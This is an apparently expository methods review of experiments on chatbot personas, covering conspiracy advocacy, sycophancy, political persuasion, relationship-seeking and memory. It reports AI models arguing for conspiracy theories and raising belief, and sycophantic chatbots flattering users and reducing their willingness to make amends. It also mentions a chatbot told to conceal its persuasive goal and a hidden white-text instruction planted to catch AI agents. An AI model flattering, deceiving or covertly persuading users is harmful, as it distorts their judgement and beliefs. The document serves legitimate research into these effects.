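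Agreement among several models is no substitute for human ratings, because models can make the same mistakes. In one part of the same research, five models scored social media posts for their stance on a conspiracy theory. The average correlation between the models' scores was 0.92, but their combined score had a correlation of 0.77 with a human coder's on 150 posts that the researchers had chosen as a demanding test.

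### When the AI won't play its part

Costello and colleagues needed to check that the AI systems complied because they asked them to argue for conspiracy theories, which developers try to prevent. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated their belief again. Those who had heard the case for a theory also had a corrective conversation before leaving.

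The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A language model with access to the web scored the AI's factual claims from 0 (false) to 100 (true). In each cell of the table, the first figure is for when the AI argued for the theory.

| AI | Complied (for / against) | Accuracy of claims (for / against) | Change in belief (for / against) |
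|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% / 98% | 65.0 / 77.2 | +13.6 / −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% / 99% | 67.5 / 87.0 | +11.9 / −12.9 |
| GPT-4o limited to true claims | 85.2% / 99.5% | 85.6 / 89.9 | +4.6 / −11.0 |

The researchers included no control conversation, so they compared participants' beliefs before and after the conversation. They point to earlier studies in which beliefs hardly changed after an unrelated chat.

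In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it, on average. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to one of four newer models. When instructed to argue for the conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4%. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Without the compliance check, readers could mistake this drop for the effect of poor arguments for the theory, when GPT-5.2 had usually argued against it.

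Instructing the AI that argued for the theory to use only true claims made its claims more accurate, as intended, but also made it abandon its assigned side in 14.8% of conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these conversations and found that the AI often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the AI abandoned its side. The average change across all conversations was +4.6 points, so belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest.

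The rise in belief was therefore 7.3 points smaller than with standard GPT-4o. Slightly more than half of that reduction came from the conversations where the AI didn't comply, and the rest came from weaker persuasion where it did. Costello and colleagues instead attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance. The split is approximate because the two experiments recruited participants separately and the AI may have complied more readily with some theories than with others.

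The compliance check used only the AI's first substantive reply. It would miss an AI that started on its assigned side and later drifted from it, so a team with longer conversations should also score the final replies. Checking accuracy by counting false claims won't detect an AI that misleads people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Among the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points.

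### Why participants' impressions can mislead

In the second of these experiments, the AI's claims were about 20 points less accurate when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Participants still rated the two versions as about equally biased, so a team that used perceived bias as its manipulation check would have concluded that the versions were equally fair. Participants also thought the version arguing for the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information. In a pooled analysis of compliant conversations from all four experiments, however, participants rated the debunking AI better overall. The paper does not explain the reversal.

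Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found the opposite mismatch. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. They rated the AI 0.11 standard deviations less objective than people who saw no banner did, and trusted it less. Everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions, so the banner alone caused the difference in perception.

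Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reliably reducing its influence. But the two effects may be similar in size. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity. The reductions in belief were not statistically significant, but their intervals extend to reductions of about 0.2. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that warnings can change people's impressions of an AI than that they leave its influence intact.

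One reason people miss sycophancy may be that they feel understood rather than flattered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best. A person who feels understood may truthfully answer "no" when a survey asks whether the chatbot flattered them. Hedrih reports that Rathje and colleagues, in earlier research on political opinions, referred to people's "blindness to sycophantic AI".

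Most participants in a randomized experiment also have nothing to compare their chatbot with. Someone who receives three compliments can't know that people in the other group received none, and may assume three is normal for a chatbot. A pilot can let people talk to several versions and compare them, as Kirk and colleagues did when calibrating their steering vector. This shows whether people can perceive the difference, but not whether those who meet only one version will notice anything.

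People also differ in how much they notice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested alerts about manipulative patterns in AI conversations. One alert made people less likely to go along with the AI, but reported awareness of manipulation did not differ significantly across the five conditions. People who trusted AI more tended to report less awareness (correlation of −0.33). The researchers measured both trust and awareness after the task, so the conversation may have influenced either one.

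A team shouldn't exclude participants who fail to notice the persona. If the persona flatters people, for example, those who notice the flattery may be more suspicious than average, and comparing only them with everyone who used the plain chatbot would undo the random assignment.

### Analysing the conversations that failed

Suppose the invented team scores its transcripts and finds that the flattering chatbot kept to its persona in 75% of conversations. In the rest, it stopped giving compliments after the user admitted being at fault. The team should first compare all participants by the chatbot they were assigned, including those whose chatbot didn't keep to its persona. This intention-to-treat analysis gives the effect of assigning someone to the flattering chatbot, which is still 3 points.

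Dropping the failures can exaggerate the effect, even though it might seem like a fairer test of the persona. Suppose the true changes in certainty are as follows (all values are invented).

| Participants | Share | Plain chatbot | Flattering chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona would be delivered | 75% | +3 | +7 | 4 |
| Persona would fail | 25% | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | +2 | +5 | 3 |

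If the team drops the failed conversations, the flattering group's average rises to 7. The plain group's average stays at 2, because that group still includes the people who admit fault. The apparent effect is 5 points, although the true effect is 4 even among people who received the flattery.

The team can instead estimate the effect where the persona was delivered by dividing the difference between the full groups by the difference in delivery rates:

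effect where delivered = 3 / (0.75 − 0) = 4 points

The 0 is the share of plain conversations that were just as flattering. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, from about 2 points to about 2.6, so the interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 6.6. The estimate applies only to the kind of people for whom the prompt works, and it depends on several assumptions:

- **A failed persona has no effect.** People whose chatbot failed must end up where the plain chatbot would have left them. If some leftover praise raised their certainty by 1 point, the effect where delivered would be (3 − 0.25 × 1)/0.75, or about 3.7 points.
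- **The plain chatbot doesn't flatter.** If it did so in 15% of conversations, the team would divide by 0.60 and get 5 points. That calculation also assumes that nobody would be flattered by the plain chatbot but not by the flattering one.
- **Delivery is all or nothing.** A chatbot that flatters for five minutes and then stops doesn't fit either category.
- **The labels are correct.** A judge that approves 95% of successful conversations and 40% of failed ones would report a delivery rate of 81%, which would reduce the estimate to 3.7 points.

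The first assumption clearly fails for the AI limited to true claims. When it didn't argue for the conspiracy theory, it often argued against it, and belief fell sharply. Dividing the overall rise of 4.6 points by the compliance rate would give about 5.3 points, compared with the 7.8 implied for conversations where the AI complied. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the effect of full compliance. The first doesn't account for the fall in belief when the AI didn't comply, and the second excludes theories that the AI did not defend.

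Costello and colleagues made a better comparison by working out how the AI would have responded to the opposite instruction. They compared people whose AI argued for a theory with people whose AI argued against one it would also have been willing to defend. This removed the unpromising theories from both groups. In these groups, arguing for a theory moved belief 3.1 points less than arguing against it (95% interval 0.1 to 6.1), but the analysis was exploratory and the interval nearly reaches zero.

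The invented team could do something similar if participants describe their quarrel before either chatbot replies. It would send every participant's description, in both conditions, to the flattering chatbot several times and keep only the participants for whom the chatbot usually stays in persona. The two groups would remain comparable because everyone wrote the description before the treatment began. This works only for failures that the opening message can predict, so it would miss a failure that occurs because a user admits fault halfway through.

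### Asking without changing the answer

Asking participants about flattery before their final rating could shrink the effect the team wants to measure, because only people in the flattering group have compliments to discount.

There is indirect evidence that drawing attention to an AI's motives can have this result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt such systems to persuade, and that the AI may present information selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference. If a question about flattery had as large an effect, the invented team's 3 points would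 shrink to about 1.6.

A question after a conversation may affect people much less than a warning before it, because they have already heard the AI's arguments without being on guard. Even the banners that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues kept on screen throughout the chat had no reliable effect on people's judgements of their own conflicts. The size of the risk is therefore uncertain, but the team can avoid it by measuring the outcome before asking the question.

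Asking about flattery after measuring the outcome creates a smaller problem, because the outcome may influence the answer. Someone who has just said she was entirely in the right may remember the chatbot's praise as fair. The team could randomize the order of the questions to test whether it changes the effect, but with 1,000 people the margin of error for that change would be about 4 points, which is larger than the effect itself. Asking about flattery in a separate pilot would be better.

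## How closely do the experiments resemble ordinary use?

Suppose all the invented team's checks succeed, and flattery raises certainty by 3 points. The effect might still be different in ordinary use. The team paid its 1,000 participants, chose the subject, set the length at ten minutes and told everyone that researchers would read the conversation. Someone who opens a chatbot at midnight after an argument with a friend chooses the time and the subject, can stop after one reply, and may return the next evening.

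Ecological validity is how closely an experimental situation resembles the one it is meant to represent. Low ecological validity doesn't make the 3-point effect wrong for the people in the study, but the effect on the midnight user could be larger or smaller.

### Somebody else's quarrel and one's own

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of advice at two levels of realism. Its three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

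The first two experiments used vignettes, short written scenarios taken from four posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined being the writer and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers used one of two system prompts to instruct the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

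Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The last two columns give the sycophantic group's average rating minus the other group's.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, varying the style of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
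| Vignettes, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint did not include the middle experiment, so the effect on how much people felt they were in the right seemed to halve, from about 2 points to about 1, when they discussed their own lives. The middle experiment makes that drop less striking, because its effect was already half a point smaller than the first experiment's, even though it reused replies from the first and followed almost the same procedure.

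The published percentages also suggest that the drop came mainly from the people whose AI disagreed with them, who conceded less over their own conflict than over a stranger's. Sycophancy raised the rating by about 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the live chat, which implies that the groups that met disagreement averaged roughly 3.3 and 4.2. The sycophantic groups' average barely changed, at about 5.3 and 5.2. Perhaps people are harder to talk out of their own side of a story, or perhaps they had less to concede in the live chat, where the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. The forum had already condemned the behaviour in the vignettes.

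### What the live chat gained and lost

In the live chat, participants had a real relationship in mind, knew details that no vignette contains, and could argue back. The researchers gave up some control in exchange, because every participant brought a different conflict and every conversation took its own course. No outsider had judged who was at fault, so a higher rating can't be counted as a worse judgement. The two versions also differed in content, since the sycophantic one raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies and the disapproving one did so much more often.

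The live chat still differed from ordinary use. The researchers turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits, mainly because those recruits had experienced nothing "very similar" to any of four example situations, such as leaving somebody out. The researchers also steered people towards fairly minor disputes to avoid causing distress.

The comparison condition is a bigger problem, because few people meet a chatbot that treats whatever they did as morally unacceptable. The sycophantic version was closer to ordinary use. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions about as often as it did. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did include a neutral AI, in an additional experiment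 with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral AI did. Those outcomes aren't the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the 1-point effect came from the disapproval.

### Friendly wording and a human name

The vignettes were better suited to testing one detail at a time. In the first experiment, whether the reply sounded warm or neutral did not significantly affect how much participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It also did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on either outcome.

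In the second, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. Those who believed this rated the adviser about 1 point higher for moral trust and were more willing to come back, but they were not detectably more influenced. Ordinary users know they are talking to an AI, and this result gives little reason to expect that knowledge to protect them from sycophancy.

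Both results come from a single written reply. Tone could matter more over weeks of conversation, when people decide whether to return.

### Topics, stakes and real actions

Experimenters tend to choose topics on which people can still change their minds. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* admitted only people whose belief in the conspiracy theory was between 25 and 75 out of 100. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used issues with moderate initial support for one set of conversations. These choices avoid ratings already at the end of the scale, but they probably make the effects larger than they would be for the average opinion.

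Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a menu of emotional topics or a menu of British policy debates, then let them choose from its 25 topics. Reliance on the AI was 8.6 points higher with emotional topics, but differed by only 2.7 points between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding personas. A team that assigns the topic for convenience may therefore be holding constant something that affects people more than the trait it is studying.

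Moving a slider also has no consequences for a participant. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

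The prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the prompt asking for facts and evidence was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for signing, at 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on petition signing. With only 15 conditions, their estimate of 0.05 is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.5. The randomized comparison of prompts in the first experiment is better evidence that the two effects can differ. The facts prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations and the other prompts raised it by 0.07, but they raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively). A team that measures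 only attitudes could therefore misjudge which persona most influences behavior.

### Reading and talking

Many experiments replace the conversation with a text, which is cheaper and easier to control. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants randomly assigned to a conversation were persuaded more than those assigned to a 200-word message, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The messages must therefore have moved attitudes by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

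Cheng and colleagues' written replies had larger effects than their live chat, which seems to be the opposite of what the persuasion experiments found. But they also used different people, conflicts and instructions for the two formats. The persuasion experiments held the task constant, so they are the better guide to what conversation adds. They don't show whether the exchange itself produces the larger effect, because a nine-minute conversation also contains far more material than a 200-word message.

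### What is left after a month

Most of these studies measure the outcome within minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. At those rates, an immediate 10-point change would shrink to about 4 points.

The effect probably fades more slowly over time. If about 40% of it remained after each month, only 1% would be left after five months. But in the experiments that pitted AI against expert debaters, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points, or 15%, remained after five to ten months. The two projects used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough.

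A rating taken immediately after one conversation overstates that conversation's lasting effect. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day may be influenced more than such a rating shows, because the next conversation can start before the effect of the last one has worn off.

### One session and four weeks

Besides their four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues ran a second study with the same steered personas. In that study, 1,506 other people each had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

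Over the four-week study, the relationship-seeking AI became less appealing even as users grew more attached. Users at first found it more engaging than the colder versions, but the gap shrank, partly because its users tired of it and partly because users of the colder versions came to like them more. Users' sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending.

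The contrast between the two studies points the same way:

| Effect of relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Single session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

People also said goodbye to the AI more often after four weeks than after one session. The odds doubled, though Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye. Since 44% said goodbye after four weeks, about 28% must have done so after one session.

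Random assignment supports comparisons of personas within each study, but participants weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. People who sign up for a month of daily chats may be more inclined to grow attached. The four-week group also answered the questions in the table on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered them about a month after theirs, so some of the apparent benefit of repetition may be due to recency. To separate the effects of repetition and recency, researchers would have to recruit everyone for a month, randomly assign them to one session or twenty, and ask the questions at the same interval after the last session.

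Longer studies don't all agree. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 Americans either had no AI or discussed personal topics every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Participants felt more understood by the AI over time, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version, whereas it declined in Kirk and colleagues' study. The two studies differed in trait, country and topics, so the reason is unclear. The sycophantic group also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), a difference that a single session could hardly have detected. They spent no less time with other people.

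### Paid attention

Nearly all the participants in these studies came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Researchers often add further pressure to stay attentive. Conlon and Schwardmann promised extra money to the half of their participants whose conversations were most engaged and on-topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people couldn't leave the page for the first 30 seconds.

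Payment doesn't fully explain why participants keep talking to the AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven. The paper still expresses doubt that many people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues raise the same doubt about their petitions.

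Paying participants to talk with a chatbot inflates estimates of its effect on a whole population. If only one person in 20 would hold such a conversation unpaid, a 3-point effect on those who do averages out to 0.15 points across the population.

An average effect can also hide a large effect on the people who matter most, those who would seek out a flattering chatbot. A third of Kirk and colleagues' representative British sample had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. If flattery made the keenest tenth of users 10 points surer of themselves and everyone else 2.2 points surer, the average would still be about 3 points, far less than the effect on the keenest users.

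### Guessing the purpose

Participants know they are in a study and may try to work out what it is about. If a chatbot has just told a participant eight times that she was right, and she is then asked how right she was, she can easily guess the expected answer. Participants who want to be helpful may give that answer. In an experiment like Cheng and colleagues', this would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Real petitions offer some protection, because few people would give their email address just to please a researcher.

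Correctly guessing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can also make participants wary. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment with 1,500 people and a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. Some participants saw only a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its goal. Revealing the instructions reduced persuasion. Participants who guess the chatbot's goal on their own may resist in the same way, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on an unsuspecting user.

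The balance probably depends on the trait. People seem more likely to be suspicious in a political argument than in a friendly chat about a quarrel. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner warning of sycophancy had no reliable effect on how right people felt they were.

### Participants who let an AI answer

Some participants use their own AI to do part of the work. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish people who use a language model for parts of a task, such as wording an answer, from people who let an AI agent complete the whole study. They also warn that people may behave differently merely because they suspect AI is involved.

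Nobody knows how common it is for participants to use AI on their own during a study. In one pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of them may have been using AI, but people also copy text for other reasons. In a study by another team, up to 24% of participants used a language model after being asked not to.

AI agents that complete a study for participants can make the measured effect smaller or larger. Suppose they do so for 10% of participants in each group of the invented study. If the agents give the same ratings whichever chatbot they talk to, the measured effect falls from 3 points to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they accept the chatbot's praise and rate their certainty 10 points higher with the flattering one, it rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7. AI-written answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which can make an estimate look more precise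 than it is.

For their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, added automated tests for bots, and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. About 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% followed the hidden instruction. Most of those who followed the instruction had passed the bot tests, so no single check would have been enough.

These defences can make the situation less natural. Somebody seeking advice about a quarrel with a friend might well paste in the friend's messages, but if the chat window blocks pasting, they have to summarise them instead. A team could allow pasting in the conversation, record when it happens, and block it only where participants write their answers.

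## Do the results hold for deployed products?

Even if the invented team's participants behaved as they would at home, they would be talking to a chatbot that nobody outside the study uses. The team picked a model, wrote a short system prompt and connected both to a survey. A company may start from the same model, but it adds its own instructions and tools and keeps changing them.

| Part of a product | In a typical experiment | How it could change a persona's effect |
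|---|---|---|
| Developer's system prompt | Researchers write their own | It may already ask for warmth or discourage flattery |
| Memory | Each conversation starts afresh | The chatbot can praise people for things they said weeks ago |
| Web search | Off | Search can add facts, which may persuade people whatever the persona |
| Voice | Text only | A tone of voice can convey warmth that the words don't |
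| Safeguards | Only those trained into the model | The product may refuse or redirect a conversation |
| Interface | One chat window inside a survey | People can ask for another reply or start again |
| Updates | One fixed version | The persona may change without notice |

Researchers have tested only some of these differences. A team can, however, measure whether its chatbot behaves like the models that companies release.

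### Placing a persona among released models

The team sends the same messages to its own chatbots and to many released models, and one judge scores all the replies with the same rubric. Suppose the plain chatbot gives 0.3 compliments per reply, the flattering one gives 1.6, and released models range from 0.2 to 0.9. The 3-point effect then comes from a chatbot that flatters people more than any of those released models. If certainty rose linearly with the number of compliments, replacing the plain chatbot with the most flattering released model would add about (0.9 − 0.3)/(1.6 − 0.3) × 3 = 1.4 points. To test the assumption of linearity, the team would need a chatbot that gives an intermediate number of compliments.

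To compare their two advisers with other models, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote 60 standard opening messages, one for each of the two leanings in each of their 30 decisions. They sent these to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The ordinary adviser was fairly typical, with 64.8% of the models scoring as less sycophantic. The more sycophantic adviser scored higher on sycophancy than all 54.

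The ordinary adviser is therefore the better guide to how released models affect choices. The more sycophantic adviser shows what a company could produce by adding one sentence to a prompt.

This placement compares models, though, not whole products. All 54 models received the researchers' own system prompt, which asked for a friendly conversation and replies of about two sentences. ChatGPT was the only product from which Conlon and Schwardmann also collected replies directly, and they conclude that the ordinary adviser was about as sycophantic as ChatGPT. In 24.4% of cases, the judge found no argument on either side, and the researchers counted the reply as evenly balanced. A model that rarely gives arguments would therefore look neutral even if it flattered people constantly. But the more sycophantic adviser also scored above every other model on separate ratings of agreement and flattery.

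First replies also exaggerate the difference between the advisers. In its first replies, the ordinary adviser was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic adviser was 66 points more likely. Over whole conversations, the figures were 29 and 59, so the difference fell from 43 points to 30. A team that uses opening messages to compare its persona with others should repeat the comparison with longer conversations.

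Kirk and colleagues compared their steered Llama personas with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each model's relationship-seeking from 1 to 10 on 100 test prompts, and also scored the steered Llama at several steering doses. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39).

The typical 2025 model, at 0.28, falls between two versions that participants used, the default Llama at 0 and the moderately relationship-seeking version at 0.5. Comparing those two is most relevant to ordinary products, whereas the study's main results compare all positive doses with all negative ones. Kirk and colleagues point out that current models are close to 0.5, the dose with the largest effects, but 0.28 is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0. No participant received a dose of 0.28, so its effect has to be estimated from the fitted curve.

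Two models with equal scores may also affect people differently, because one may get its score through humour and another by claiming to have lived through something similar. Conlon and Schwardmann offer some evidence that their score predicts effects. Across their tasks, when the share of supporting arguments in the first reply was 10 percentage points higher, the adviser narrowed the gap between opposing choices by about 0.07 standard deviations less. That pattern comes from comparing tasks given to the same two models, so it may not hold between models.

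A placement also goes out of date, and faster for some traits than for others. Conlon and Schwardmann found only a small and statistically insignificant rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the study's more sycophantic adviser. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year in the models that Kirk and colleagues scored. In their earlier tests, one unit of dose raised the steered model's score by 2.39 points, so a year's rise would equal a dose of about 0.4. If the trend continued, the median model of 2026 would be near a dose of 0.7, above the level at which attachment peaked. This is a rough projection from two tests with different prompts and judges, but researchers could check it by sending the same 100 prompts to current models.

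### A field experiment inside a product

Researchers can also randomize the persona inside a deployed product. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform whose chatbot answers questions and makes images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 9,586 newly registered users to one of two system prompts for 18 days. Both groups used the same model, which has about 8 billion parameters.

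For 4,865 people, the chatbot had a relational prompt, which instructed it to use a warm, nurturing voice, acknowledge people's feelings before answering, say "we", and ask how they felt about the conversation. For the other 4,721, it had a non-relational prompt, which instructed it to use a steady, authoritative voice, state the answer first, and avoid "unnecessary emotional processing".

The table shows how much more people used the chatbot with the relational prompt. The percentages come from the main analysis, and the amounts per user come from a simpler check.

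| Outcome over 18 days | Increase | Extra per user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions (separated by 30 minutes of inactivity) | 8.1% | 0.13 |
| Total time | 10.6% | 3.7 minutes |
| Exchanges (a user's message and the response) | 24.2% | 2.3 |
| Variety of purposes (from 0 to 1) | 5.8% | 0.015 |
| Files created | 12.3% | 0.22 |
| Separate goals the files served | 12.1% | 0.19 |

These people were using a real product for their own purposes, so the experiment is good evidence that a system prompt can change how much people use a chatbot. The size of the change is less certain than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues analysed exchanges with a Poisson model, whose standard errors are accurate only if the variance is about equal to the mean. The average user had 10.8 exchanges with a standard deviation of 41.4, so the variance was about 160 times the mean. The simpler check, which doesn't rely on that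 assumption, gives 2.3 extra exchanges with a margin of error of about 1.7, or an increase of between 7% and 41%.

Li and colleagues also grouped people by the purpose of their first message, which people sent before seeing any reply from the persona. In the first session, the relational prompt had no detectable effect on the 3,960 people who began with a task, such as editing a picture. It increased exchanges by about 16% both for the 3,248 who began by socializing and for the 1,884 who began by looking for information or ideas.

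The information seekers also created 18.7% more files, which the paper treats as a sign that their extra conversation was productive. But the Poisson model again understates the uncertainty. These people created 0.47 files on average, with a standard deviation of 1.28. Allowing for that spread gives an interval of roughly −7% to +52%, so the gain could easily be chance.

The evidence that people came back is stronger, because it rests on a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't have this problem. The relational prompt raised the share of people who returned for a later social session by 1.2 percentage points, and the share who returned with a task by 1.5 points. The effect on the number of sessions also seemed to grow, from 3.4% in the first six days to 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six, although the differences between periods were only marginally significant. But in the four-week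 study by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings of relationship-seeking AI declined over time. Both findings can be right, since people may keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less than they did at first.

The extra exchanges are harder to interpret. The relational prompt told the chatbot to check in with people, which invites replies. The researchers' classification counts brief replies such as "Yes, please" as socializing, so a chatbot that asks more questions could increase both the number of exchanges and the apparent variety of purposes without people wanting anything more from it. The non-relational chatbot was instructed to answer immediately, which may have left less to ask about.

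The two prompts also differed in much more than warmth. The relational prompt asked for long, flowing sentences and softening words such as "perhaps", while the non-relational prompt asked for short sentences, bullet points and no hedging. No group used the chatbot without either prompt, so the non-relational prompt may simply have put people off.

Li and colleagues measured only use, not whether people became more attached, changed their minds or felt better, so the experiment can't confirm the psychological effects found in surveys. They also note that a created file doesn't prove that the user got what they wanted. A platform could test for psychological effects by inviting a random sample of users from both groups to answer a few questions. The results also come from new users of one platform with a small model, and one author works for the company behind the platform.

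### Adding memory

Products increasingly remember their users, while most persona experiments use a chatbot that doesn't. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested what difference this makes. In their Google DeepMind study, 992 people completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions:

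- **Control:** the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
- **Memory:** the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey:** the chatbot received a summary of a long questionnaire that the person had filled in beforehand, covering personality, values, life events and hobbies.

People rated the memory and survey chatbots as more personalized than the control, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but felt no closer to them. Closeness rose day by day at about the same rate in all three groups, and averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.25 points, so a large effect is unlikely. Personalization also made no detectable difference to how much people regretted sharing information, how useful they found the chatbot, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a test at the end.

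The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the memory chatbot, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. People who used the memory chatbot also accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the final test. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the many outcomes tested, so they need to be replicated. People in the survey group ended the week more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the control group, and this difference held after correction.

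On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But the memory chatbot had nothing stored yet. As they acknowledge in a footnote, its system prompt already contained the instructions for personalizing replies, and this wording may explain the difference. In the published prompts, only the personalized versions include instructions to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions. A cleaner control would use the same instructions as the personalized versions but leave the memory empty.

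Kirk and colleagues also randomized memory in their four-week study and found that it had little effect. Participants easily noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to past conversations and 33.0 when it did not. Memory did not change how engaging or likeable they found the AI, or their emotional and social health. It did lead them to see the AI as slightly more of a friend (by 3.0 points) and AI as more conscious (by 4.5 points). Even without memory, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalized than the others, so a warm persona can apparently give people some of the sense of being known that memory is supposed to provide.

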